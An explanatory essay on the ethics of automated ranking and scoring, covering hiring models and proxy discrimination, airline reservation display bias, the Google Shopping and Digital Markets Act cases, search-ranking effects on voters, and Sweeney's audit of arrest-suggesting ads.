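# The ethics of automated judgment before foundation models: search rankings, job advertisements and scored decisions

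## How a machine comes to judge people, and what its critics asked

Automated judgment is the use of software to rank, score or sort people, or the things people look for, in place of a human decision. By the 2010s, search engines ranked web pages this way, advertising platforms picked audiences, employers sifted applications, and American courts consulted scores that estimated whether a defendant would be arrested again. Most of these systems turned a record into a number, and a person or another program acted on it. Researchers in computer science, law and philosophy asked whether such judgments were fair, whether the people judged could understand or contest them, and who was accountable for bad ones. Some of this work predates the boom in machine learning. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had sorted bias in computer systems into three kinds by 1996.

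Most of the disputes concern one particular step between the record and the decision, so a small example helps.

### From old files to a ranked list

Suppose a firm has one opening for an analyst, ten applicants, and a recruiter with time for four interviews. The firm has kept the files of 1,000 earlier applicants, 300 of whom it hired, and it buys software to rank the new ten.

The software needs a target variable, the measurable outcome it will predict. The files don't record who was a good analyst, so the firm uses "hired", which they do record. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, that choosing a target variable involves a value judgment. Reasonable people disagree about what makes an employee good, and one definition may exclude far more women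 or older people than another. "Hired" is also a weak measure of a good analyst, since it records what recruiters did and not how anyone worked. Sales closed or performance reviews would come closer, but as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, managers' prejudices can affect the reviews and customers' prejudices can affect the sales.

The next step is to choose the input features, the details about each person that the program may use, such as degree, college, years of experience and distance from the office. Employers rely on a college's name, even where it is a poor guide to skill, because it is free to read and a work sample is not. Barocas and Selbst observed that this produces more mistakes about people from groups who seldom attend the famous colleges. Somebody at the firm decides whether to pay for better information about them, usually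 without noticing that they are making a choice.

Training is the search for a formula that fits the old files. For an applicant with features *x*, the formula estimates

r(x) = P(hired | x),

the share of similar past applicants whom the firm took on. If it hired 12 of 30 earlier applicants with a mathematics degree and three years' experience, a newcomer with the same background gets a score of about 0.40. Real files are too thin for a lookup of every combination, which is why the program needs a formula at all.

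A formula fitted to past records can only be as good as those records. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, the law review article behind the testimony, warned that a program may reproduce the prejudices of earlier decision makers. If recruiters used to turn away graduates of women's colleges, the formula will give such graduates lower scores. The records may also include too few people from some group, such as older analysts, for the program to learn what predicts success among them. Ordinary testing does little to reveal prejudice in the examples because, as Barocas (2019) noted in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, the tester checks predictions against more of the same records, so the model looks accurate. Exposing the problem would require knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, and nobody has a record of that.

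Suppose the ten scores are 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.37, 0.29, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04, and the recruiter interviews the top four. The fifth applicant scored only 0.01 less than the fourth but gets no interview.

A firm without a fixed number of interviews has to pick a cut-off, and the cut-off depends on which mistakes it minds. Write *w* for the cost of a wasted interview and *m* for the cost of missing someone worth hiring. An interview is worthwhile when r × m is greater than (1 − r) × w, which is to say when

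r > w / (w + m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5 and two applicants pass. If a missed candidate (*m*) is ten times as bad as a wasted interview (*w*), the cutoff is 1/11, or about 0.09, and eight pass. The scores are identical in both cases; only the ratio of *m* to *w* has changed, and no amount of data can determine that ratio.

Many systems skip the cut-off and display the list. This introduces the position effect, which is the extra attention an item gets for being high on the list, whatever its merit. Recruiters start at the top and tire as they read. Search engines treat clicks as evidence that a page is relevant, but a user may have clicked the first link because it was first.

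The results then go back into the firm's files. Nine applicants are recorded as "not hired", six of them without an interview, and if the firm retrains the program next year, those nine records count as evidence about people like them. The firm finds out whether the person it hired was any good, but nothing about how the fifth applicant would have done. A similar loop occurs in search, where pages that appear often attract more links, which raise their ranking further.

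### Why deleting a column does not delete a trait

Protected groups are people who share a trait, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that removing the trait from the data, the obvious precaution, is ineffective because other features still reveal it. They call this approach "fairness through unawareness."

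A feature that stands in for something else is a proxy. Some proxies are strong, such as the name of a women's college. Weak ones do the same work in numbers. Imagine a clue that is one and a half times as common among women as among men: a hobby, a website, a turn of phrase. In a pool that is half women, one such clue raises the probability that an applicant is a woman from 50% to 60%. Five independent clues raise it to 88%, and ten to 98%. (Real clues overlap, so real figures climb more slowly, but a browsing history contains thousands of them.)

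Training adjusts the program to fit recruiters' past decisions, without any instruction to consider sex. If those recruiters marked women down, any combination of features that tracks sex improves the fit, so training may produce nearly the same ranking even if developers delete the column that records sex.

A firm can sometimes delete the proxies as well. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because it knew that American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Other companies kept it. Some cases are harder. The age at which people start programming differs between the sexes, for example, but years of practice also matter to a programming job. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a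 relevant feature becomes too closely tied to a protected group to use. That seems right, and it means that a statistician alone cannot decide which features to drop.

### What counts as discrimination

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, is applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, a disparate impact claim has three stages. The applicant first shows that a practice falls more heavily on the group. US agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of this. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary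 to the business. The applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would do less harm.

According to *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), direct discrimination by a trained system is fairly easy to detect, because an investigator can check whether the program uses a feature that identifies the group. Detecting indirect discrimination requires comparing outcomes between groups, and the comparison alone does not show what caused the gap.

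Barocas and Selbst separate models that discriminate because they are inaccurate from models that discriminate because they are, in a sense, too accurate and pick up real inequalities through proxies. The legal test has a gap when it comes to the second kind. An employer defends a selection procedure largely by showing that it predicts something important about the job, which is what the software is built to do. The defence is therefore strongest where the program reproduces an existing inequality most accurately, provided the trait it predicts matters to the work.

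The two prohibitions also conflict. A designer must ignore the protected trait to avoid direct discrimination, but must look at it to detect and correct indirect discrimination. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* treats this as a paradox and proposes altering the training data before the program uses them, instead of blocking the trait or leaving it unchanged.

Computer scientists wanted a condition they could calculate. The simplest is statistical parity, under which groups receive an outcome in proportion to their share of the relevant population. If five of the ten applicants are women, two of the four interviews go to women. Anyone can check this without knowing who is qualified, but ignoring qualifications is also a weakness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues observed in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that a firm could meet the condition while choosing the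 "wrong" members of a group, perhaps to discredit it. Hardt and colleagues added that when the outcome differs between groups, as loan default rates might, parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

Dwork and colleagues offered a rule about individuals instead: people who are similar for the task at hand should get similar treatment. Formally,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where d is an agreed distance between two people and D is the distance between their chances of each outcome. Say that the agreed distance between the fourth and fifth applicants is 0.01. Their chances of an interview may then differ by one percentage point at most. A hard cut-off gives one of them certainty and the other no chance, so it breaks the rule, and the firm would have to hold something like a lottery near the line. The difficulty is who decides how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to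 be public, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. They admitted that justifying one was among the hardest parts of their scheme. Later definitions compare groups by their error rates or by what a given score means, and these came into open conflict over risk scores in criminal courts.

### Six concerns

Critics worried about more than fairness between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016) reviewed the debate in *The Ethics of Algorithms* and set out six concerns, a framework that many later writers adopted.

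Three of the six are about evidence. The evidence may be inconclusive, because a score of 0.37 is only a probability based on correlation, yet someone still chooses to act on it as though it were conclusive. The evidence may be inscrutable, so that neither the applicant nor the recruiter can see how the college, degree and commute produced the score. Or it may be misguided, as with the tainted files, because conclusions are no more reliable or neutral than the data behind them.

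Two more concerns are about effects. Unfair outcomes can follow even from sound evidence, as with the accurate proxy. Transformative effects are changes in how people live and see the world once such systems are common. For example, applicants start writing résumés for the software, or a platform shows people a narrower range of material based on its guess about what they want. Mittelstadt and colleagues connect this concern with autonomy and with control over one's own information.

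The last concern, traceability, applies to all the others. When the fifth applicant loses out unjustly, the cause may be a past recruiter's habits, the vendor's choice of target variable, a programmer's error or the firm's cut-off, so each party can blame another.

The categories overlap, and the map does not rank them or resolve conflicts between them, so it works better as a checklist than as a theory. It has lasted, though. In 2021, members of the same Oxford group reviewed the literature again, drawing on 118 articles published after the first review, and kept all six headings. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* also uses the map's vocabulary.

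### The case for the machine

None of this shows that the recruiter would do better unaided. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered some twenty comparisons between the judgment of trained professionals and a simple statistical rule, on questions such as who would break parole or succeed in training. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professional or better. One large advantage of a rule is that it always produces the same result from the same facts.

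Later research on fixed, well-defined tasks has mostly reached the same conclusion. Barocas and colleagues, who are critics themselves, cite a 2002 study in which automated loan underwriting was more accurate and less racially unequal than human underwriting. Barocas and Selbst also accepted that data mining might reduce discrimination by leaving less room for an individual's bias. Critics of a score therefore need to compare it with whatever would replace it.

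Still, Meehl's result supports some systems much more than others. It concerns how accurately a method predicts an outcome observed later, such as a parole violation. In the hiring example, the outcome is the recruiters' own past decision, so a program that predicts it well imitates the recruiters. It may apply their standards and prejudices more consistently than they did.

Meehl also recognised that a professional may know a decisive fact that the rule leaves out. For example, a man who goes to the cinema every week will probably not go with a freshly broken leg. Automated systems often have no field for such a fact. Barocas and colleagues report a case in which an assessor visited a person to decide whether they were eligible for a state-funded carer. The form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee.

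Decisions about hiring, lending and benefits seldom rest on one person's hunch. Institutions make them through procedures, with reasons and appeals, because individuals are inconsistent and biased. Critics therefore argue that software should be compared with the whole procedure, and that a more accurate score may still be a loss if it removes the chance to object.

### What foundation models changed

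A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that works on text. These models came into wide use in the early 2020s and changed the first half of the hiring example more than the second. The firm no longer needs 1,000 old files or a target variable of its own, because the developer has already trained the LLM to predict text on an enormous body of writing and then adjusted it to follow instructions. A recruiter can give the LLM the job description and a résumé and ask for a mark out of 100.

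Some of the value judgments are now made in the developer's training, where the employer can't see them, and some in the wording of the recruiter's request, which can change the mark. There may be no column called "sex" to delete, because the input is the whole résumé, including the name, hobbies and phrasing. The recruiter then sorts the marks and interviews four people, as before, and never learns how the fifth would have done.

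## Airline reservation screens and Google Shopping: rankings run by a competitor

The firm in the hiring example wanted a good analyst but had no other stake in which applicant came first. Some companies, however, run rankings that include their own products. American regulators faced this problem on a large scale in the early 1980s, when travel agents sold most airline tickets and looked up flights on terminals connected to an airline's computer. American Airlines owned the largest of these reservation systems, Sabre, and United Airlines owned its main competitor, Apollo. Other airlines needed to be listed in both because the agents seldom looked anywhere else.

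### Flights on the second screen

In *Airline Competition* (1986), the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, found that before 1984 the reservation systems were crudely biased, listing their owners' flights first. Christian Sandvig and colleagues recall in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) that American Airlines' president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for having built Sabre.

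*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gives more attention to a less obvious preference. Sabre and Apollo ranked flights by sensible criteria such as total travel time, but they also favoured connections on which the passenger stayed with one airline throughout. Suppose a traveller from Phoenix to London changes planes in New York. American can fly both legs, but British Airways can fly only the second, so its passenger has to reach New York on another airline. The traveller changes planes and clears customs either way, yet the trip flown entirely by American ranks higher. The preference had some justification, since a single airline is then responsible for the luggage and for a missed connection. But it put foreign airlines at a disadvantage, because they had few flights inside the United States, along with US airlines that did not fly abroad.

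The terminals showed only two to five flights at a time, so a slightly lower place could lose an airline many bookings. Friedman and Nissenbaum cite an estimate that 90% of the tickets travel agents booked came from the first screen. With four flights to a screen, the fifth-best flight might be only ten minutes slower than the fourth, yet it would appear on the second screen and compete with every flight below it for the remaining 10% of bookings. The 90% figure overstates the effect of position, because non-stop flights came first and most passengers want a non-stop flight. But Friedman and Nissenbaum's argument holds even if the effect was small, because a few per cent of bookings could decide whether an airline survived.

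The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted rules that took effect in November 1984. The rules barred reservation systems from using an airline's identity to order the flights on their main displays. According to GAO, the systems' owners also had to share the data their systems generated, at a reasonable cost, and stop charging some airlines more than others for a booking. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985.

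The rules gave rival airlines a fairer place on the screen and cut the extra revenue that the owners earned from their systems. They required booking fees to be equal but not low, and when United and American set uniform fees, some airlines' charges rose by as much as 264% on Apollo and 600% on Sabre, though others paid less than before.

Airlines that owned reservation systems kept other advantages. Sabre and Apollo together still held 71% of the market in 1988, and GAO noted that an agent might find it easier and more reliable to book the airline that hosted the system. The owners replied that the differences hardly affected bookings and that they were removing them. The Department of Transportation (1988) examined a "halo effect", the additional revenue an airline earned through its ties with the agents who used its system, which rules about sorting could not prevent. The preference for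 single-carrier connections is not tied to a named airline, and the complaints about it that Friedman and Nissenbaum cite date from 1988, four years after the rules. In 1997, regulators were still dealing with a change to Apollo's displays that, according to complaints described in the Federal Register (1997), benefited United.

The US government dropped the rules in 2004. By then the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, and passengers could look up flights on the web. The Department of Justice supported looser rules because it assumed the sales were permanent, and it wanted close scrutiny of any airline that tried to buy a stake again. It evidently thought that airline ownership had been the underlying problem.

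### Three kinds of bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. Under this definition, a system that loses bookings at random is not biased, because its errors are not systematic. A system that regularly puts slow flights last is not biased either, because that ordering is not unfair. They sort biases by origin, and the reservation systems can illustrate each kind.

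Preexisting bias comes from attitudes, practices or institutions that predate the program. American's managers wanted to sell the airline's own seats, and their programmers wrote that preference into the software. A designer can also introduce such bias without noticing, by absorbing the habits of an industry or society.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from the way designers solve a technical problem. On a small screen, for example, the software has to show flights in batches. If the ranking regularly puts certain airlines in the later batches, a slight difference in rank becomes a large difference in bookings, whatever the designers intended.

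Emergent bias appears only after a system is in use, because its users or circumstances change. Friedman and Nissenbaum imagine a group of domestic airlines that builds a system that favors single-carrier connections. Every member can offer such connections, so the preference is harmless. When foreign airlines join, the same code puts them at a disadvantage.

Sorting the cases by origin is useful because each origin calls for a different repair. A ban on favouring the owner deals with the first, a larger screen or a different layout helps with the second, and the third requires someone to keep checking a system after it has passed its tests. The sorting is less useful to an outsider trying to assign blame, because the same preference for single-carrier trips could be a deliberate favour to American or a leftover from when air travel was simpler, and the list of flights looks identical in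 both cases.

### Ranking the web

Nissenbaum went on to study search engines with Lucas Introna. In the abstract of *Shaping the Web* (2000), they wrote that search engines raise "not merely technical issues but also political ones." An engine has to decide which pages to index and in what order to show them. Introna and Nissenbaum argued that both decisions systematically favour some kinds of site over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. People rarely find low-ranked pages, so the web would become narrower than its open architecture allowed and its supporters had hoped.

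Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that users would leave a search engine that gave bad results. A searcher who never sees a page has little way of knowing that it was missing, whereas an airline passenger can discover that there was a cheaper flight. They also doubted that there would be enough competition between engines, and thought that even a market that responded well to its customers would cater to majority tastes and leave smaller interests out. They therefore wanted public oversight, and wanted search companies to disclose how they index and rank pages.

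Neither happened. Ten years later Laura Granka, a researcher at Stanford who also worked for Google, reassessed the argument in *The Politics of Search* (2010). She held that the general principles of ranking were already public, in textbooks and academic papers, and that only the exact weights were secret. She argued that publishing the weights would help spammers far more than ordinary searchers, few of whom would read them. It would also let engines copy one another, so a site that ranked badly on one would rank badly on all of them, which is worse for diversity than a few competing engines with secret weights.

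Granka's positive case rested on clicks. If users choose the third result more often than the first two, an engine can treat it as more useful and move it up. Searchers thus "vote" on the ranking, which newspaper readers cannot do with the front page. A later discussion, *Does Google shape what we know?*, uses the term "auto-demo-cracy" for the same idea, that an automaton rules and the users determine what it does.

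The argument about spam is strong, and it still limits what a regulator can sensibly ask a search company to publish. The argument about voting is weaker, because the order of the results influences which ones people click. *In Google We Trust* (2007), a study by Bing Pan, Granka and colleagues, showed this by tracking students' eyes as they searched. Some students saw Google's results in the normal order, some saw the first two swapped, and others saw the top ten reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top even when the descriptions were less relevant. When the order was bad, they looked around more but still did worse at finding the answer. A search engine can correct for this by estimating how many clicks a page would have received in another position, but without that correction, clicks are weak evidence of which pages people prefer.

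Granka also contrasted editors, who decide case by case, with search engines, which apply one algorithm to everything. The European Commission complained that Google did not apply the same algorithm to its own service, Google Shopping.

### Google Shopping

A comparison-shopping site collects prices from many online shops. Someone who wants a washing machine types in the model, sees who sells it and for how much, and clicks through to a shop, which pays the site for the visit. Many of the site's visitors come from Google, which had run its own comparison service since 2002, first called Froogle and eventually Google Shopping. In 2009 a small British competitor, Foundem, complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Commission opened a case in 2010 and reached a decision in June 2017.

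The Commission found two practices. First, Google ranked rival comparison sites with its general algorithm, which included adjustments that demoted pages with little original content. Comparison sites mostly list other companies' products and prices, so these adjustments affected them severely. According to the Commission, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. Second, Google exempted its own service from those adjustments and showed it in a box with pictures, at or near the top of the first page. The Commission objected to the combination, which competitors could not match, rather than to demoting thin pages or showing a box in itself.

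The Commission supported this with evidence about where users click. The ten results on the first page generally received about 95% of all clicks, and the first result on the second page about 1%. The Commission also had experiments in which the top result was moved to third place and its clicks fell by about half. The page had not changed, so the loss came from its position. The click shares alone, like the 90% of airline bookings, could not show this, because the best results may simply come first. After demotions, traffic to some rivals fell suddenly, by 85% in the United Kingdom and up to 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's British service grew 45-fold over the whole period.

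Google argued that the box improved its results because people looking for a product want pictures and prices, and another list of links to other search sites only adds a step. It also argued that the Commission had ignored Amazon and eBay, which were drawing shoppers away from comparison sites anyway. That is surely partly true, but slow competition from Amazon does not explain why a site's traffic collapsed when Google demoted it.

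The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival comparison sites the same as its own. In September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal. Its reasoning relied on Google's dominance in search, comparison sites' dependence on Google traffic they could not replace, and the position effect, meaning users' concentration on the top results. The Court did not hold that a dominant company may never favour its own products.

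As a remedy, Google began to run Google Shopping as a separate business that bids against rivals for places in the box. Whether this ended the abuse is still disputed. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that the remedy had ended it, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. A Stockholm court disagreed and awarded damages to Klarna, which owns the comparison site PriceRunner.

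### The Digital Markets Act

The 2017 case took seven years to investigate and another seven in the courts. In 2022, while Google's final appeal was pending, the EU turned the principle into a standing rule. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids a "gatekeeper", a platform on which many businesses depend to reach customers, from ranking its own services above similar ones from other companies. The rule has applied to Google Search since March 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had broken it and fined the company €460 million. The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) lists services including shopping, flights, trains, lodging, maps, translation, sports results and games.

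Someone who searched Google for "play solitaire" got a playable game at the top of the page, which Google had programmed itself rather than found on the web. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* sets out the test that the Commission used. The test is met if Google offers something distinct from search on the results page, other companies offer something similar that also appears there, and Google treats its own version better. "Ranking" covers every form of prominence, including pictures, the amount of information and the buttons a user can press. A rival with a plain link below an interactive map is therefore ranked lower in the legal sense, even if the two are next to each other.

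The Commission needed traffic figures to prove harm in 2017, but under the DMA, favouring one's own service is a breach regardless of its effects. This makes cases quicker, but the decision therefore does not establish whether European users are better off with a different page.

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the required changes "product degradation driven by a small group of self-serving complainants", in a statement quoted in Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). Google argued that the law lets a search engine answer in any format, so a price table or a map is still a search result and not a separate service. The Commission agreed that a search engine may use any format, but replied that a display becomes a separate service once people can use it to filter and compare offers with a view to buying.

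On 8 September 2026 Google introduced a new results page in Europe. It shows one specialised search engine, such as Booking.com or Expedia, prominently at the top, then two more with fewer details, then a row of hotels or airlines without live prices (Foo, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*). Google said that its earlier DMA changes had already cut free direct-booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. This objection is more serious than the general complaint about quality, because hotels that sell directly are also third parties, and a rule meant to protect Google's competitors may move customers from those hotels to a large intermediary that charges commission. But every figure behind the warning comes from Google, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*.

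Google's algorithm still decides which specialised engine gets the top place. The airline rules likewise changed what the owner could take into account but left the owner in charge of the list. In July, the Commission called the changes Google was testing "substantial progress", while continuing to assess others. It can impose periodic penalties if it finds that Google still does not comply. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal against the decision. The appeals it lodged in September concern two other DMA orders, on Android and on sharing search data.

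### From clicks to choices

Moving a link changes how many people click on it, but it is harder to establish whether it also changes what they buy or believe, since they may click on the first link, dislike it and go back. The travel site Expedia once showed some visitors hotels in random order, so that better hotels were no more likely to come first. Using this data in *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu found that people were more likely to click on a hotel if it was higher on the page, but that position made no further difference to which of the clicked hotels they booked. Studies like this one later gave researchers the measurements of attention by position that they needed for formulas about fair exposure.

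Politics may differ, because a voter has no price or room size to compare. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in *The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), with five experiments on 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants read about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because they were unlikely to have opinions about it. They read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. Then they spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine, which gave everyone the same 30 real web pages, and answered again. One group saw pages favourable to Gillard first, a second saw pages favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a mixture.

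The researchers measured the change in the number of people who backed the candidate whom the ranking favoured:

shift = (x′ − x) / x,

where *x* is the number before the search and *x′* the number after. In the large American experiment, with 2,100 people, the shift was 37.1%. That is not 37 percentage points. If 50 of every 100 people supported the candidate at first, about 69 did afterwards, a gain of 19 points. This is still enormous by the standards of political persuasion. Many participants did not notice the bias, and the researchers could hide it better by placing one page for the other candidate near the top.

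The fifth experiment is the most informative because it took place during India's 2014 election, with 2,150 undecided voters choosing among real candidates. The shift fell to 10.6%, a gain of about three and a half points for a candidate who started with a third of the group's support.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the Australian test in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the pages for each candidate eliminated the shift.

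So the effect replicates under these conditions, but the conditions are the weak point. Participants had one source of information, searched once, and answered minutes later. A real voter also has friends, television, campaign leaflets and usually a party. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments and estimated the average effect of contact such as canvassing and mail on people's choice of candidate at zero. The search experiments also show what a company could do with a skewed ranking, not that any company has one. Robertson later led a study of people's actual searches around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, *Users Choose to Engage with More Partisan News than They Are Exposed to on Google Search* (2023), whose title gives the main result. It is probably fair to conclude that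 order can influence people who know little and search once, and that nobody knows how many votes this changes, though a small number could decide a close election.

### Answers above the links

In 2024 Google began to place "AI Overviews", short answers written by an LLM, above its links for American users, and it later added AI Mode, a search page that works more like a chatbot. Readers of a ranked list can at least see that there are several sources and choose among them, but when Google supplies a written answer it has already made that choice, and readers may not look any further.

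The best-known evidence on clicks comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative. Pew's comparison is also limited because summaries appear more often for full questions, and someone who asks a question may need only a sentence in reply. The data cannot separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the query, so the true loss of clicks could be smaller than seven percentage points.

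Publishers are certain they are losing readers. In 2025 a group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission that Google used their articles to write the answers, and that they could not refuse without also disappearing from search. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in the United States the same year on similar grounds. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for these answers. The complaint resembles the one about comparison sites, but here the company that controls the list also uses the entries to make a competing product.

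Pew found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most frequent sources in both AI summaries and ordinary search results, though the summaries linked to government sites somewhat more often. An answer may still misrepresent its source. In a 2025 test led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists in 18 countries assessed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The test covered chatbots, not AI Overviews, and newer models may well do better. But *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that AI Overviews had given misleading medical information, and Google removed some of the answers.

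The strongest evidence on persuasion again comes from conversations. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), had people talk with an LLM that argued for a candidate before the 2024 US election. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect among opposition voters was closer to ten points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI Overview is not instructed to win an argument and gives a single answer, so these results do not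 carry over directly. They do suggest that the wording of an answer can sway people, and an audit of rankings would miss the wording.

The DMA decision of July 2026 does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. According to the European Commission's press release, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and talks will continue. It is legally unclear whether a written answer is a separate service or just another way of presenting search results. In a case about an AI Overview, a Frankfurt court interpreted the concept of a separate service narrowly but left the underlying question open. The Commission took a broader view of sports results, holding that a panel built mostly from licensed data does not come from searching the web. That reasoning applies less easily to an answer written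 from pages Google has crawled than to one written from data it has licensed.

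## Arrest-record ads and pictures of occupations: what search results say about groups

Foundem and the rival airlines could count the visitors and bookings they lost, but search results also describe people, who have no such figures and may never see the page. In 2012 Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, searched for her own name and got an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records such as addresses and criminal histories, and had no arrest record for her in its database. Searches for three women named Jill brought up neutral advertisements from the same company, although it had arrest records under all three names.

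### Names and the word "arrest"

Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) tested whether this was a pattern. It was an outside audit, a test by someone who cannot see a system's code but can vary the inputs and compare the outputs. Sweeney took most of her first names from two earlier studies, which had used Massachusetts and California birth records to find names that parents of one race chose far more often than parents of the other. These included DeShawn, Ebony, Geoffrey and Jill. She added Latanya and Latisha, for a total of 63 names.

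Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people, because advertisers bid on exact combinations of first and last name and invented names might have produced no advertisements. She found some by searching for a first name together with a degree, such as "Ebony PhD", and others on PeekYou, a site that compiles people's online profiles. Where she could judge from a photograph, 88% of the people with "Black" names looked Black and 96% of those with "white" names looked white, so the names were a good proxy for race.

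In September and October 2012, Latanya Sweeney searched for every name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried advertisements supplied by Google. Only Instant Checkmate's advertisements used the word "arrest", so the main comparison concerns them.

| Site | Names given mainly to | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black babies | 488 | 291 (60%) |
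| Reuters | white babies | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black babies | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | white babies | 66 | 53 (80%) |

Sweeney used a chi-square test to see whether chance could explain the gap. On Reuters, 53% of all the company's advertisements mentioned arrest. If race made no difference, Black names should have received about 260 of those advertisements, and they received 291. The test compares each observed count *O* with the expected count *E* and adds up the results for all four combinations of race and wording:

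χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 14.32.

A value that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries, and one as high as Google's 7.71 less than once in a hundred.

The test overstates the evidence because it treats every advertisement as independent, when ads for the same first name tended to use the same wording. On Reuters, the arrest wording appeared 81% of the time for Dustin, a "white" name, and 25% of the time for Imani, a "Black" one. But counting each first name in Sweeney's table equally still gives averages of 59% for "Black" names and 47% for "white" ones, so the result does not depend on a few common names.

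A larger difference gets less attention. On google.com, Instant Checkmate showed ads for few of the white names. About 40% of all the Black names she searched there brought up an ad suggesting an arrest, compared with 4% of all the white names. This comparison is rougher because the white people she found through PeekYou had a larger presence on the web, which may have affected the bidding.

### Why the audit could not find the cause

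Instant Checkmate gave Google a list of names, several versions of its ad text and a bid, the amount it would pay per click. Google held an auction among advertisers who wanted the same name and usually put the highest bidder first. It showed the versions of an ad equally often at first, then shifted towards those that attracted more clicks.

Race could have entered at any of these steps. The company might have attached the arrest wording to Black names, though its founders told Sweeney that it assigned texts by last name, not first name. It might have bid more for some names than for others, which would affect whether its advertisement appeared. The public's clicks may also have produced the pattern. Suppose that visitors click on the neutral wording 10 times in 1,000 for either name, but on the arrest wording 11 times for DeShawn and 9 times for Geoffrey. A program that favours the more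 popular text will come to show "Arrested?" more often for DeShawn and less often for Geoffrey, even if nobody at either company thought about race. Sweeney also wondered whether how Google stored advertisements for quick delivery favoured texts it had already loaded.

These explanations all predict the same advertisements on the results page. Sweeney could see the advertisements but not the bids, the texts the company had submitted or the record of clicks. To separate the causes, she would have had to buy advertisements herself and hold the text and the bid constant, as researchers later did with job advertisements on Facebook. Her study therefore shows that a disparity existed but does not establish who produced it.

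American employment law offered little help. Among the names that drew an Instant Checkmate advertisement on Reuters, 40% of the Black names and 52% of the white names got the neutral wording. That is a ratio of 77%, which would fall short of the four-fifths guideline if this were hiring rather than advertising. Sweeney pointed out that to bring a claim under Title VII, a person would need an arrest record and proof that an employer had used the advertisement.

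### Pictures of people at work

Image search can mislead people about a group without naming anyone. Someone who searches for "engineer" sees pictures of strangers and may infer from them what sort of person becomes an engineer. For *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) collected Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and paid people to label the sex of those shown. They dropped searches that gave unclear results, such as "baker", which returned people with the surname Baker. For the remaining 45 occupations, they compared the share of women in the pictures with US labour statistics.

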